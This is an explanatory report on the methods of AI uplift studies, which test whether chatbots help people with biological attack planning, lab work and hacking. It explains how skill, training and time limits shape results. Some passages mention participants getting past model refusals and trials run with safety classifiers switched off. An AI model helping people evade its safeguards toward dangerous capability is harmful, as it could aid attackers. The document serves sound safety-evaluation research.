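# How participants' skill with AI tools, training and time limits affect AI uplift studies

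## What uplift studies measure and how skill, training and time affect it

An uplift study is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers have run such studies on programming, medicine and legal work. They have also used them to test whether a chatbot would help someone cause serious harm, for instance by guiding an untrained person towards a biological weapon. In these studies of harm, volunteers can't be given the dangerous task itself, so they do a harmless substitute, such as ordinary laboratory procedures or an exercise on a practice network built for hacking.

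Uplift is always relative to some other set of tools. The typical comparison is internet search, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Others use the term more loosely. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses "uplift" for any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK government's AI institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. Although the word implies a gain, uplift can be zero or negative, because AI access can leave people no better off or slow them down.

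If 10% of people succeed with the internet and 25% with the AI system, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the factor in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* because it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. The factor becomes infinite when nobody succeeds without the AI system, and they treat this as a warning that the system has given people an ability they lacked. Percentage points are steadier in small studies, where one lucky success without the AI system can change the factor from infinite to modest.

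AI developers run uplift studies before they release a model, and universities, independent research groups and government institutes run them too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had conducted such studies and discussed 16 studies with them. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six were about biology, seven tried in some way to gauge worst-case misuse, and three will probably never be made public, for commercial or security reasons.

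The results of uplift studies inform decisions about model release and safeguards. OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making biological threats, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, and Anthropic to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Developers could once rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, because a model that knew less than human experts was unlikely to help an attacker much. Luca Righetti, who helped run a large uplift trial, pointed out in a 2026 essay for the AI evaluation organisation METR that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks. A high score cannot rule out the danger,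 but it also does not show that an untrained person could use the knowledge.

### Random assignment

Fifteen of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were randomised controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign each participant to one of two groups, or arms. The treatment arm gets the AI system, generally along with the internet, while the control arm gets only the internet.

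Uplift studies assign participants to groups at random to deal with confounds, which are differences between the groups, other than AI access, that could themselves produce the difference in results. If participants chose their own group, the more motivated and technically able might choose the AI system, and they would probably have outperformed the others even without it. Random assignment balances patience, past biology courses and all other traits across the groups on average, including traits that nobody thought to measure.

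One of those traits is tool proficiency, which is skill at prompting models, checking their answers, and combining several models and other tools. It matters because not everyone who uses a model gets its best performance from it. Evaluators call getting that performance elicitation, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that poor elicitation can lead them to badly underestimate a model. Engineers do the elicitation in automated tests, but in an uplift study the participants do it, using skills they already had or learned during the study, so the result depends on both the model and the people using it.

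A model working alone can score very differently from people working with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include the model on its own as a third condition, which makes such a gap visible. How much people use a model is a poor guide to how well they use it. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the participants who used the models most did no better than the rest.

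In a randomised trial, proficiency with AI tools is an effect modifier, a trait that makes the effect of AI access larger for some people and smaller for others, so the measured uplift depends on who takes part. It is not a confound, because both arms contain, on average, the same mix of skilled and unskilled users, and the comparison between them is sound. One AI company practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Trials of these two kinds of user could therefore produce different results even if both were flawless.

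### When proficiency becomes a confound

Differences in training can easily confound the comparison between the treatment and control arms. If the treatment arm gets a day's onboarding, meaning instruction and practice with the AI tools, and the control arm gets none, any difference in results might come from the AI system, the course, or the two together. An instructor who demonstrates prompting with biology questions will also teach some biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) raise this risk of leakage in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and suggest giving both arms the same training, even though the control arm will have no use for the prompting instruction. A researcher could reasonably choose to study "AI plus a day's course" as the treatment, but should then attribute the result to the combination rather than to the model alone.

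Unequal hours distort the comparison in a similar way. If the treatment arm gets onboarding on top of its working time and the control arm gets only the working time, the AI users have more time to think about the task and more contact with staff.

Chance can also leave one arm of a trial with more proficient users than the other. If researchers randomly split 20 participants, ten of them proficient, into two arms of ten, one arm will get at least seven of the proficient users about 18% of the time. With 200 participants, a split that lopsided practically never happens. A properly calculated margin of error already allows for such imbalances, which is one reason small trials have such wide margins, but readers can't tell from it whether one occurred in a particular trial. Researchers can guard against them by testing proficiency first and then randomizing the skilled and unskilled participants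 separately.

Proficiency most often causes confusion when readers compare trials, which they do constantly because they want to know how fast the danger is growing. Randomisation protects the comparison between two arms of one study, but not comparisons between studies, so proficiency can confound them. If a trial in 2024 finds an uplift of 3 points and a trial in 2026 finds 15, the model has improved, but the second set of participants may also have had two more years of daily practice with chatbots, a better course or a longer deadline. Another interviewee pointed out that the problem remains even when a study is repeated with the same people, because they know the tools better six months later.

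Paskov and colleagues write that variation in AI skill may act as a confounder if it is unevenly distributed "or not controlled for" within a study. They are right about uneven distribution, but in a randomised trial, uncontrolled variation makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

### The average user and the best user

An average uplift figure can hide large differences between participants, and it depends on how many of them can use the AI system well. In a hypothetical study, one participant in ten has this skill, and access raises that person's chance of success by 50 percentage points. The other nine gain nothing, so the average uplift is 0.1 × 50, or 5 points. If four in ten had the skill, the average for the same model and task would be 20 points, and each figure would be correct for the group studied.

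An uplift of five percentage points is also hard to detect. If 20% of controls succeed and each arm has 100 people, the typical chance error in the difference between the arms is about 6 points, so researchers would usually miss a true uplift of 5. They would need roughly 1,100 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it. If they could identify the skilled tenth in advance and test only them, they would need only about 20 people per arm, because the success rates to compare would be 20% and 70%.

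Researchers cannot directly observe how much an individual gains from AI, because nobody can attempt the same task for the first time both with and without it. Looking at the top scorers in the treatment arm does not help much, since some of them would also have scored highest in the control arm. Researchers can instead measure a likely marker of skill before random assignment, then compare the skilled participants who got the AI system with the skilled participants who did not. This comparison is useful only to the extent that the marker reflects actual skill.

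Whether the average gain or the gain among the most capable users matters more depends on the decision. An employer can use the average to estimate what to expect from giving everybody the tool. A government could also use it to estimate how many more unskilled would-be attackers might succeed, provided they resemble the people in the trial. A developer guarding against a catastrophe needs to know what the most capable users gain, because one successful attacker could cause it. Vaccaro and colleagues make this distinction between worst-case uplift for determined bad actors and average gains for typical users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "maximal capability evaluations" as a separate objective in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues consulted wanted participants in safety tests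 of this kind to have had some AI training or to know the tools already.

Best-user uplift also gives a rough idea of how much uplift ordinary users will get in the future. This matters because a safety decision has to hold for as long as the model is in use, and people will keep getting better at using it. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues complained that studies conflate how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they will use it a few years after launch.

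Still, there are reasons not to look only at the most skilled AI users. Real attackers may be mediocre with AI tools. Someone very good with a chatbot may also be nearly as good with a search engine, which would make their success rate high but their uplift small. Which figure to use depends on how AI skill is distributed among people who want to do grave harm, and no trial can recruit them to find out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most laboratory studies will draw on college students, who are likely to be well motivated and to know the basics of AI already. Their skill probably falls somewhere between that of the least and most skilled users, but it is hard to say where.

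### How the number of hours changes the result

Time that participants spend learning a tool is time they can't spend on the task. How much uplift a trial can find therefore depends on how many hours participants have and the calendar period over which those hours are spread.

Here is a second toy example, again with invented numbers. People in the control arm succeed at a steady rate of 0.02 per hour, so after *T* hours the share who have not yet succeeded is exp(−0.02*T*), where exp is the exponential function. People in the treatment arm spend their first 10 hours learning the AI tools and make no progress on the task. From then on they work twice as fast as the controls, at 0.04 per hour, and the share still without success is exp(−0.04(*T* − 10)). The uplift is the first share minus the second, for any *T* of at least 10:

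uplift = exp(−0.02*T*) − exp(−0.04(*T* − 10))

The last column of the table gives the uplift from a richer toolkit, such as several models used with specialist software. People take 20 hours to learn this toolkit and then succeed at a rate of 0.08 per hour. The uplift columns use unrounded success rates.

| Time limit (hours) | Controls who succeed | AI users who succeed | Uplift (points) | Uplift with richer toolkit (points) |
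|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0% | −18 | −18 |
| 20 | 33% | 33% | 0 | −33 |
| 30 | 45% | 55% | +10 | +10 |
| 40 | 55% | 70% | +15 | +25 |
| 55 | 67% | 83% | +17 | +27 |
| 100 | 86% | 97% | +11 | +13 |

The simpler system doubles people's speed once they can use it, but learning to use it delays their start. A 10-hour trial would therefore show people with access doing worse than those without it, and a 20-hour trial would show no uplift. Uplift appears only in longer trials and peaks at about 17 points, near 55 hours.

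After that, the uplift falls because the controls are catching up. By 100 hours, 86% of controls have succeeded, so AI users can't do much better. With no time limit, everybody eventually succeeds and the uplift in success rates vanishes, although AI users still finish sooner (35 hours on average, against 50). A trial with a generous time limit can therefore miss a real advantage unless it also records how long people took. These results assume that the controls can eventually do the task. If they can't, the uplift keeps growing for as long as more AI users succeed.

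The AI users catch up with the controls at time *T* = *L* / (1 − *a*/*b*), where *L* is the learning time, *a* is the controls' rate and *b* is the AI users' rate after learning. This is 10 / (1 − 0.5), or 20 hours, for the simpler system and 20 / (1 − 0.25), or about 27 hours, for the richer toolkit. AI users catch up sooner if they work faster after learning and later if learning takes longer, but they can't catch up before they finish learning. In this example, the richer toolkit is much better for someone with a full working week, but a trial with a 24-hour limit would measure its uplift as −11 points and the simpler system's as +5. A researcher who gave participants the best tools available, hoping to see the worst case, could therefore get the more reassuring result.

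If everyone in the treatment arm completes the 10 hours of learning before the clock starts, the simpler system gives an uplift of 15 points at 10 hours and 22 points at 20, compared with −18 and 0 for the untrained group. For a fair comparison, the controls would need equivalent preparation. The trial would then measure how much the system helps people who already know how to use it, which is close to the best-user question.

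The effects of skill and time also compound. Suppose one participant in ten already knows the tools and the other nine have to learn them. At 20 hours, the skilled participants gain 22 points and the rest gain nothing, so the average gain is about 2 points. A short trial is therefore close to a test of what people could already do with AI when they signed up.

The model is crude because it ignores that people learn while they work, differ in speed, and sometimes give up. Participants in the treatment arm usually have the internet as well, so someone facing a short deadline could ignore the unfamiliar tool and do about as well as a control participant, which would keep the uplift near zero rather than strongly negative. But some of the practitioners whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed had seen AI users forget that they could search the web at all. It is also hard to know before a trial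 starts how long participants will need to learn a real system. It may take an hour for a chatbot that they use every day and weeks for a set of specialist tools.

The METR essay puts the gap between the end of a model's training and its planned release at days or a few weeks, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Outside developers may then need months more to build the software that makes the model most useful. In longer trials, the company may also update the model partway through, and the control group has more opportunities to use a chatbot secretly. A trial that fits a release schedule will therefore tend to fall in the upper rows of the table, where the time spent learning to use AI matters most. Whether such a trial understates the danger depends on how much time the attacker has. An attacker with only a free weekend also belongs in the upper rows. A group with a year has far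 more time than the bottom row covers, and its uplift depends on whether it could have managed the task without AI.

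## The first trials, 2023–24: RAND, OpenAI and Meta

RAND and OpenAI each published an uplift study of biological attack planning in January 2024, and Meta published one on hacking that July. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones they tested, so the results are out of date. The designs still matter because the three organisations handled participants' skill, training and time limits very differently, and later researchers have corrected some of their choices.

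### RAND's fifteen teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of attackers. Teams of three planned a biological attack for one of four scenarios, whose attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two chatbots, which RAND called only LLM A and LLM B. RAND randomly assigned the 12 standard teams, eight of which were in the treatment arm.

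The teams had seven calendar weeks and at most 80 hours per member, or 240 hours for a team of three. This was by far the largest time budget of the early trials, and learning to use a chatbot would have taken up little of it. Every team, including those without a chatbot, received a two-page introduction to prompting and conversing with a model, so the onboarding favoured neither arm. RAND suggested that each standard team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with experience of language models.

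Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, which stops a strong score on one from making up for a very low one on the other. The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52. The p-value for this difference was 0.64, so if the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. This comparison covers only the 12 standard teams of the 15 that RAND ran.

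The result is very imprecise because there were so few teams. RAND's figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the chatbots' effect on viability could be anywhere from a 1.2-point drop to a 0.8-point rise. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only a difference of about one point or more, and estimate that detecting 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. By the usual rule, that halving the detectable difference takes four times the sample, it would take nearer twenty times as many. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that RAND had nonetheless announced that language models did not make non-state groups more likely to carry out a biological attack. Walsh thought this might overstate the findings of a study that tested only the writing of plans.

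According to the chat logs and interviews, LLM A helped so little because it refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. LLM B refused less, but it also helped little because it gave out useful material in small pieces and its users had to check what it told them. One team was pleased with LLM B and said it got the information it needed, yet the team's plan scored 1.98, the lowest of the 12.

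RAND gave three extra teams a chatbot and the third scenario. Two "crimson" teams had relevant operational experience but little experience of biology or language models. A "black" team was highly experienced with language models, including getting past refusals, but had no biological or operational background. RAND added this team after seeing the standard teams struggle to get useful help.

| Scenario and team | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
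|---|---|---|---|
| 1, standard | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2, standard | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, standard | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4, standard | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| 3, crimson | none | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| 3, black | none | none | 5.24 |

The black team came first of all 15, and the crimson teams came last and third from last. RAND ran no crimson or black team with the internet alone, so their uplift is unknown, and the rankings can't establish whether tool proficiency decides how much a chatbot helps. The black team might well have scored as highly without the model. According to Mouton and colleagues, the team got its biology mainly from diligent reading of academic papers and did not use the model for the central tactics of its plan.

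The black team's score is also not quite comparable with the others. The team started late, so only four experts marked its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.5 points on average. Subtracting 0.5 would leave it at about 4.7, still the best score in its scenario but below the 5.11 that a standard team scored in another. The crimson teams lacked experience with both biology and models, and either gap could explain their low scores.

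Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. That is plausible, but it concerns how well teams perform, not how much they gain from a chatbot. To test whether skill with models increases uplift, RAND would have needed several proficient teams with a chatbot and several without, and the same for inexperienced teams. It had only one black team and two crimson teams, so its results can suggest that the question deserves a proper trial but can't answer it.

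### OpenAI's experts and students

The trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had more participants and far fewer hours. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, it randomly gave half the participants GPT-4 and internet access, and the other half internet access alone. Everyone worked individually on five written tasks in random order, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

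The onboarding was more substantial than RAND's. As in RAND's exercise, both arms took a course in using language models. It covered good prompting habits and common failures such as invented facts, and participants also had time to practise and ask staff questions.

Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness, which measured how much of the necessary detail an answer contained, rose by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI raised the threshold for significance to account for the number of comparisons it had made. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome tested. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

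Experts appeared to gain over three times as much accuracy as students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some spent considerable time trying to get around its refusals. By one automated count, refusals appeared in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert ones. The research version also tended to give longer answers. In one example, it listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10.

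OpenAI gave the experts the unrestricted model partly because they knew chatbots less well. About half of the students used language models every day, while very few experts did. The groups therefore differed in biological knowledge, familiarity with chatbots and the model they used, and the trial can't separate the effects of these differences. This affects only the comparison between the 0.88 and the 0.25, not either figure on its own. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from that comparison for another reason. Its students were more educated than it had intended, with a median age of 25.

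OpenAI worried that people who already used chatbots a lot would get more out of GPT-4, but it found no effect of prior use on accuracy. This is weak evidence that proficiency doesn't matter. Each treatment group had only 25 people, so splitting them by prior use left a handful in each category, and how often people use chatbots is a poor guide to their skill.

OpenAI limited the sessions to five hours for security reasons and lists this as a weakness, since a real attacker would have longer. But the median participant finished in about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. On four of the five tasks very few people scored 9 or 10, so most stopped early with an answer that the graders could still fault. A longer session would not have fixed this, because the participants lacked a real attacker's motivation to keep working.

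Participants in the treatment arm could also ignore GPT-4, and a small share of them did. The trial therefore measured the average effect of having access to the model, which is lower than the effect on those who used it. OpenAI defends this choice by arguing that real attackers may also wrongly dismiss the tool. The company also disabled the model's web browsing and data analysis for security reasons.

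To explain why it found a gain and RAND didn't, OpenAI points to its unrestricted model, larger sample and different scoring, and to the fact that it tested individuals in short sessions while RAND tested teams over weeks. But the two results may differ little, because RAND's margin of error includes a gain of 0.8 points on a nine-point scale, about the size of the gain OpenAI's experts made on a ten-point scale.

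### Meta's two hours

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B model would help people hack into computers. Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered. Half were experts in offensive security, who hack professionally, and half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Each volunteer first spent an hour on a practice hacking challenge with search engines but no language model. They then had an hour for a different challenge of similar difficulty and were encouraged to use Llama.

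Each challenge consisted of phases, from surveying the target to gaining full control of it. With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and spent less than two minutes less on each. Neither change in the number of phases completed was statistically significant, and none of the non-experts finished every phase of either challenge.

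An hour is very little time for this kind of task, and volunteers spent some of it waiting for the model's replies. Wan and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which one reply took 37 seconds to generate, about 1% of the hour. Some volunteers hesitated to interrupt long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output. One expert complained that the model "often decreased efficiency by trying to be more helpful than it needed to be". The paper's account of the experiment mentions no onboarding, so anyone who needed to learn to use the model probably did so during that hour.

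The bigger problem is that every volunteer worked first without the model and then with it. Suppose the model adds *m* phases to a person's result and an hour of practice adds *p*. The second hour then beats the first by *m* + *p*, and more volunteers would only make the estimate of that sum more precise. If half the volunteers had used the model first, their hour with it would have beaten their hour without it by *m* − *p*. Averaging the two halves would leave *m*, the effect of the model. With invented values of 0.2 for *m* and 0.5 for *p*, Meta's order shows a gain of 0.7 phases, the reverse order shows a loss of 0.3, and the average is 0.2.

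Swapping the order works only if people learn about as much from an hour with the model as from an hour without it. If they learn a technique from the model and reuse it in the hour without the model, the average will understate the model's effect. Putting people in separate groups, each working under one condition, avoids this. For example, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had one group plan an attack without a model and revise the plan with one on an added day, but they also ran groups that worked for a single day under one condition.

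Wan and colleagues list practice as a possible confound. Other confounds work in the opposite direction, such as time pressure on volunteers whose second hour ran into their next meeting. The net bias could go either way, and it probably differs between the two groups. A novice can learn a lot from an hour of trying to attack a computer, but a professional learns almost nothing. Some of the non-experts' 22% gain is likely to be practice, while the experts, who lost 6%, had no such boost to offset fatigue or haste. The order of the two hours in Meta's trial thus makes the model look better for novices than for experts even if it helps both equally.

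### Later hacking trials

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, removed the order problem while still testing each person with and without a model. They recruited 24 novices and 24 experts in reverse engineering, which is working out what a program does without its original source code. Everyone attempted two very different challenges, and the researchers randomly chose which one came with the model's help, so practice did not consistently favour either condition. The novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98% with the model and matched the experts' rate. The experts gained little, and false statements from the model sometimes misled them when they looked for security flaws.

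The participants worked for a little over two hours each on average, about the same as Meta's volunteers, but they were better prepared because the researchers sought out people who had already used language models for reverse engineering. The model was also built into their analysis software, with dedicated features for tasks such as summarising a function, so their performance probably depended less on their skill at prompting. The result therefore applies to reverse-engineering novices who already have experience with language models.

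RAND later ran a much larger trial on the same question for the UK government's AI institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave hacking challenges to 157 people of different skill levels between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Participants stayed in the same condition throughout, so practice affected both groups equally. They also had eight hours, compared with one in Meta's trial.

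Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. On the easiest of three complete attacks, the success rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among participants with more technical skill. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the AI gave people basic skills or the motivation to continue, not that they were trained to use the tools. Refusals by the AI slowed some participants. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-up attempts.

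Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. These figures are also less trustworthy than the success rates because they compare only the people who finished. If AI access changes who finishes, the finishers in the two arms are no longer alike.

Within months of the trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The only skill a user still needed was the ability to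 install the program. Both the model and the scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in several steps, had changed since the trial, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then tested people working with an agent of this kind. The researchers paired 40 participants, first by experience of penetration testing (authorised hacking to find a network's weaknesses) and then by experience with language models. One randomly chosen member of each pair worked with Claude Code, running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other worked without AI. The pairing guarded against a chance imbalance in skill between the two small groups.

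After eight hours, the participants with AI averaged 65.95 points for the weaknesses they found, and those without AI averaged 26.75. The AI user did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI; the best AI user scored 135.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once without a human user. It scored 76, above the average for people using it, but it never got from the outer network into the internal one. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI did, as did three of the 20 without. One run is too few to establish what the agent can do alone, but here its score would not have shown that human users helped it reach the internal network, the most serious thing they added. In nearly half of their interventions, users told the model what to do next. In another fifth, they restricted or stopped it, often to keep it within the authorised targets. Criminals would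 not have to respect those limits, so on that count the trial may understate what the same people could do as attackers.

### Whether experts or novices gain more

The early trials differ on who benefits from AI. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, while Meta's non-experts gained and its experts did worse. RAND had no control team for either its crimson or its black team, so their results can't show who gained.

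There are good reasons to expect either novices or experts to gain more from AI. Novices have more to learn, so a model that can supply expert knowledge should help them most. Aguirre and colleagues call this "skill-levelling" and think there may be a hint of it in their own figures. But experts can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live hacking contest in which the more expert competitors wrote richer, more technical prompts, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Knowledge of the subject was in effect part of tool proficiency. A contest of this kind can't show how the same competitors would have done without AI, so it explains how experts might gain more but doesn't show that they do.

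Which effect is stronger probably depends on how reliable the model is at the task. If its answers are usually right, the expert's ability to check them matters little and the novice catches up, as happened with comprehension in the trial by Basque and colleagues. If many are wrong or incomplete, only someone with background knowledge can use them. If the task is too hard even with the model, as RAND's harder hacking challenges were in 2025, neither group can show a gain. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the replies. They expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

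The early disagreement may not be real. OpenAI measured gains in points on a marking scale, while Meta measured percentage changes from each group's unaided performance. A 22% rise on a low base can be smaller in absolute terms than a 6% fall on a high one. Detecting a difference between the gains of two equal-sized groups also takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average gain of the same size. OpenAI and Meta had too few participants to establish the average gain, let alone a difference between experts and novices.

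## Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI systems help untrained people do laboratory work, whereas RAND's and OpenAI's biology studies measured only what people could write down. It recruited 153 novices from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors, wrote in the METR essay that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

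Between 26 June and 22 August, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all, nearly twice the 80 hours that RAND allowed each member of its planning teams. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later task in measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no method. They had to find a procedure, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

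The 77 people in the treatment arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, switch between them and run several at once. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous biology, were off. The 76 people in the control arm had the same internet access with AI tools blocked. Nobody in either arm could study the tasks outside the sessions, post questions online or message anyone for help. These rules gave both arms the same number of working hours and made secret chatbot use harder. Four control participants admitted to occasionally using chatbots, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

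### Training before random assignment

Before Active Site assigned anyone to an arm, every participant took a four-hour course in using language models. It covered prompting, tools for reading images and documents, and ways to catch invented facts. Some of its exercises were related to biology, but none came from the trial's tasks.

Both arms took the course, so the extra instruction and contact with staff can't explain a difference between them. The course also came before random assignment, when nobody knew who would get the models, so future control participants had no reason to pay less attention. Anyone who quit because the course was tedious would have left before being assigned to an arm.

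Only access to the models differed between the trial's arms, although its main paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, at one point describes the comparison as models plus training against the internet alone. Every group received the same amount of training, so the trial can't show how much the training affected the results. The results apply to people with four hours of general instruction and whatever they picked up over the following eight weeks.

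The participants were in some ways better placed than a real attacker because they had a laboratory, materials and models without safety classifiers. But an attacker could work in the evenings, practise with the models at home and ask strangers for advice. An attacker would also have a stronger motive than hourly pay and a completion bonus, although the participants were diligent, attending 37 of the 39 sessions on average. The trial paper warns against using its results to estimate the worst case.

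### Results

Active Site had registered completion of all three core tasks in advance as the main outcome. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five people without them (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the group without models to 6.9 points in favour of the group with them.

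The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without them. The p-value was 0.059 on a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from the models. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would roughly double that figure. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant on the same one-sided test. Excluding people who drop out can unbalance the two arms, though here 64 remained in each.

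The treatment arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. This average includes participants who never succeeded, counting them as still trying on the last day. It avoids the weakness of the speed comparisons in RAND's hacking trial, which left out people who never finished.

People with models did slightly better at virus production (18% against 12%) and RNA measurement (10% against 7%), and slightly worse at cloning (16% against 18%). Chance could easily explain each difference. Active Site also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found the group with models ahead at 21 of them. This count overstates the evidence, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at every later step. An analysis that used only the furthest step each person reached gave an 81% to 96% probability that models aided progress, depending on the task.

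Active Site added an analysis pooling all five tasks because so few people had completed the harder ones. It estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect of mid-2025 models on novices like these, but it does little to rule out a moderate one.

### How well participants used the models

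Participants in the treatment arm averaged 23 prompts a day each, but their totals over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. The real share may be lower, because Active Site could count images only on OpenAI's and Google's systems, and Anthropic's Claude accounted for about a quarter of all tokens.

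The trial paper reports that neither heavier use nor more uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. The trial also found no sign that prior experience with language models changed how much people gained from having them. These tests are too weak to show that tool proficiency made little difference.

For every standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). By the central estimate, a fairly heavy user, one standard deviation above the average, had 1.9 (1.39²) times the odds of a fairly light user, one standard deviation below. With an average success rate of 69%, that means success rates of about 75% and 61%, a gap as large as the difference between the two arms. But the interval is so wide that the heavy user's odds could be anywhere from half to more than seven times the light user's, so the test could have missed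 a large effect.

The comparison by usage is also observational, because Active Site assigned access to the models at random but participants chose how much to use them. Someone whose cells keep dying has more to ask about, so problems in the lab can lead to heavier use and hide a real benefit. But conscientious people may both ask more and work more carefully at the bench, which would make the models look more useful than they were. The data do not show which effect was stronger.

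Active Site ran the tests on cell culture alone because too few people completed the other main tasks. Cell culture was probably the wrong task for these tests. The chat transcripts show that participants easily got step-by-step instructions for it, so a clever prompt may have added little. They struggled to get accurate help with cloning, which required the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular materials. Proficiency was therefore more likely to matter for cloning, but only 12 people in the treatment arm succeeded at it.

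People who reported more experience with models seemed, if anything, to gain less from access. The estimated effect of access on the odds of success shrank by 43% for each standard deviation of reported experience, although the interval runs from a 72% fall to a 16% rise. Taken at face value, this makes it unlikely that experienced users gained much more at cell culture than less experienced ones. But the trial asked people about their experience instead of testing their skill, and Active Site collected its baseline surveys at the fifth session. By then participants had spent several days with or without a chatbot, which might have affected their answers.

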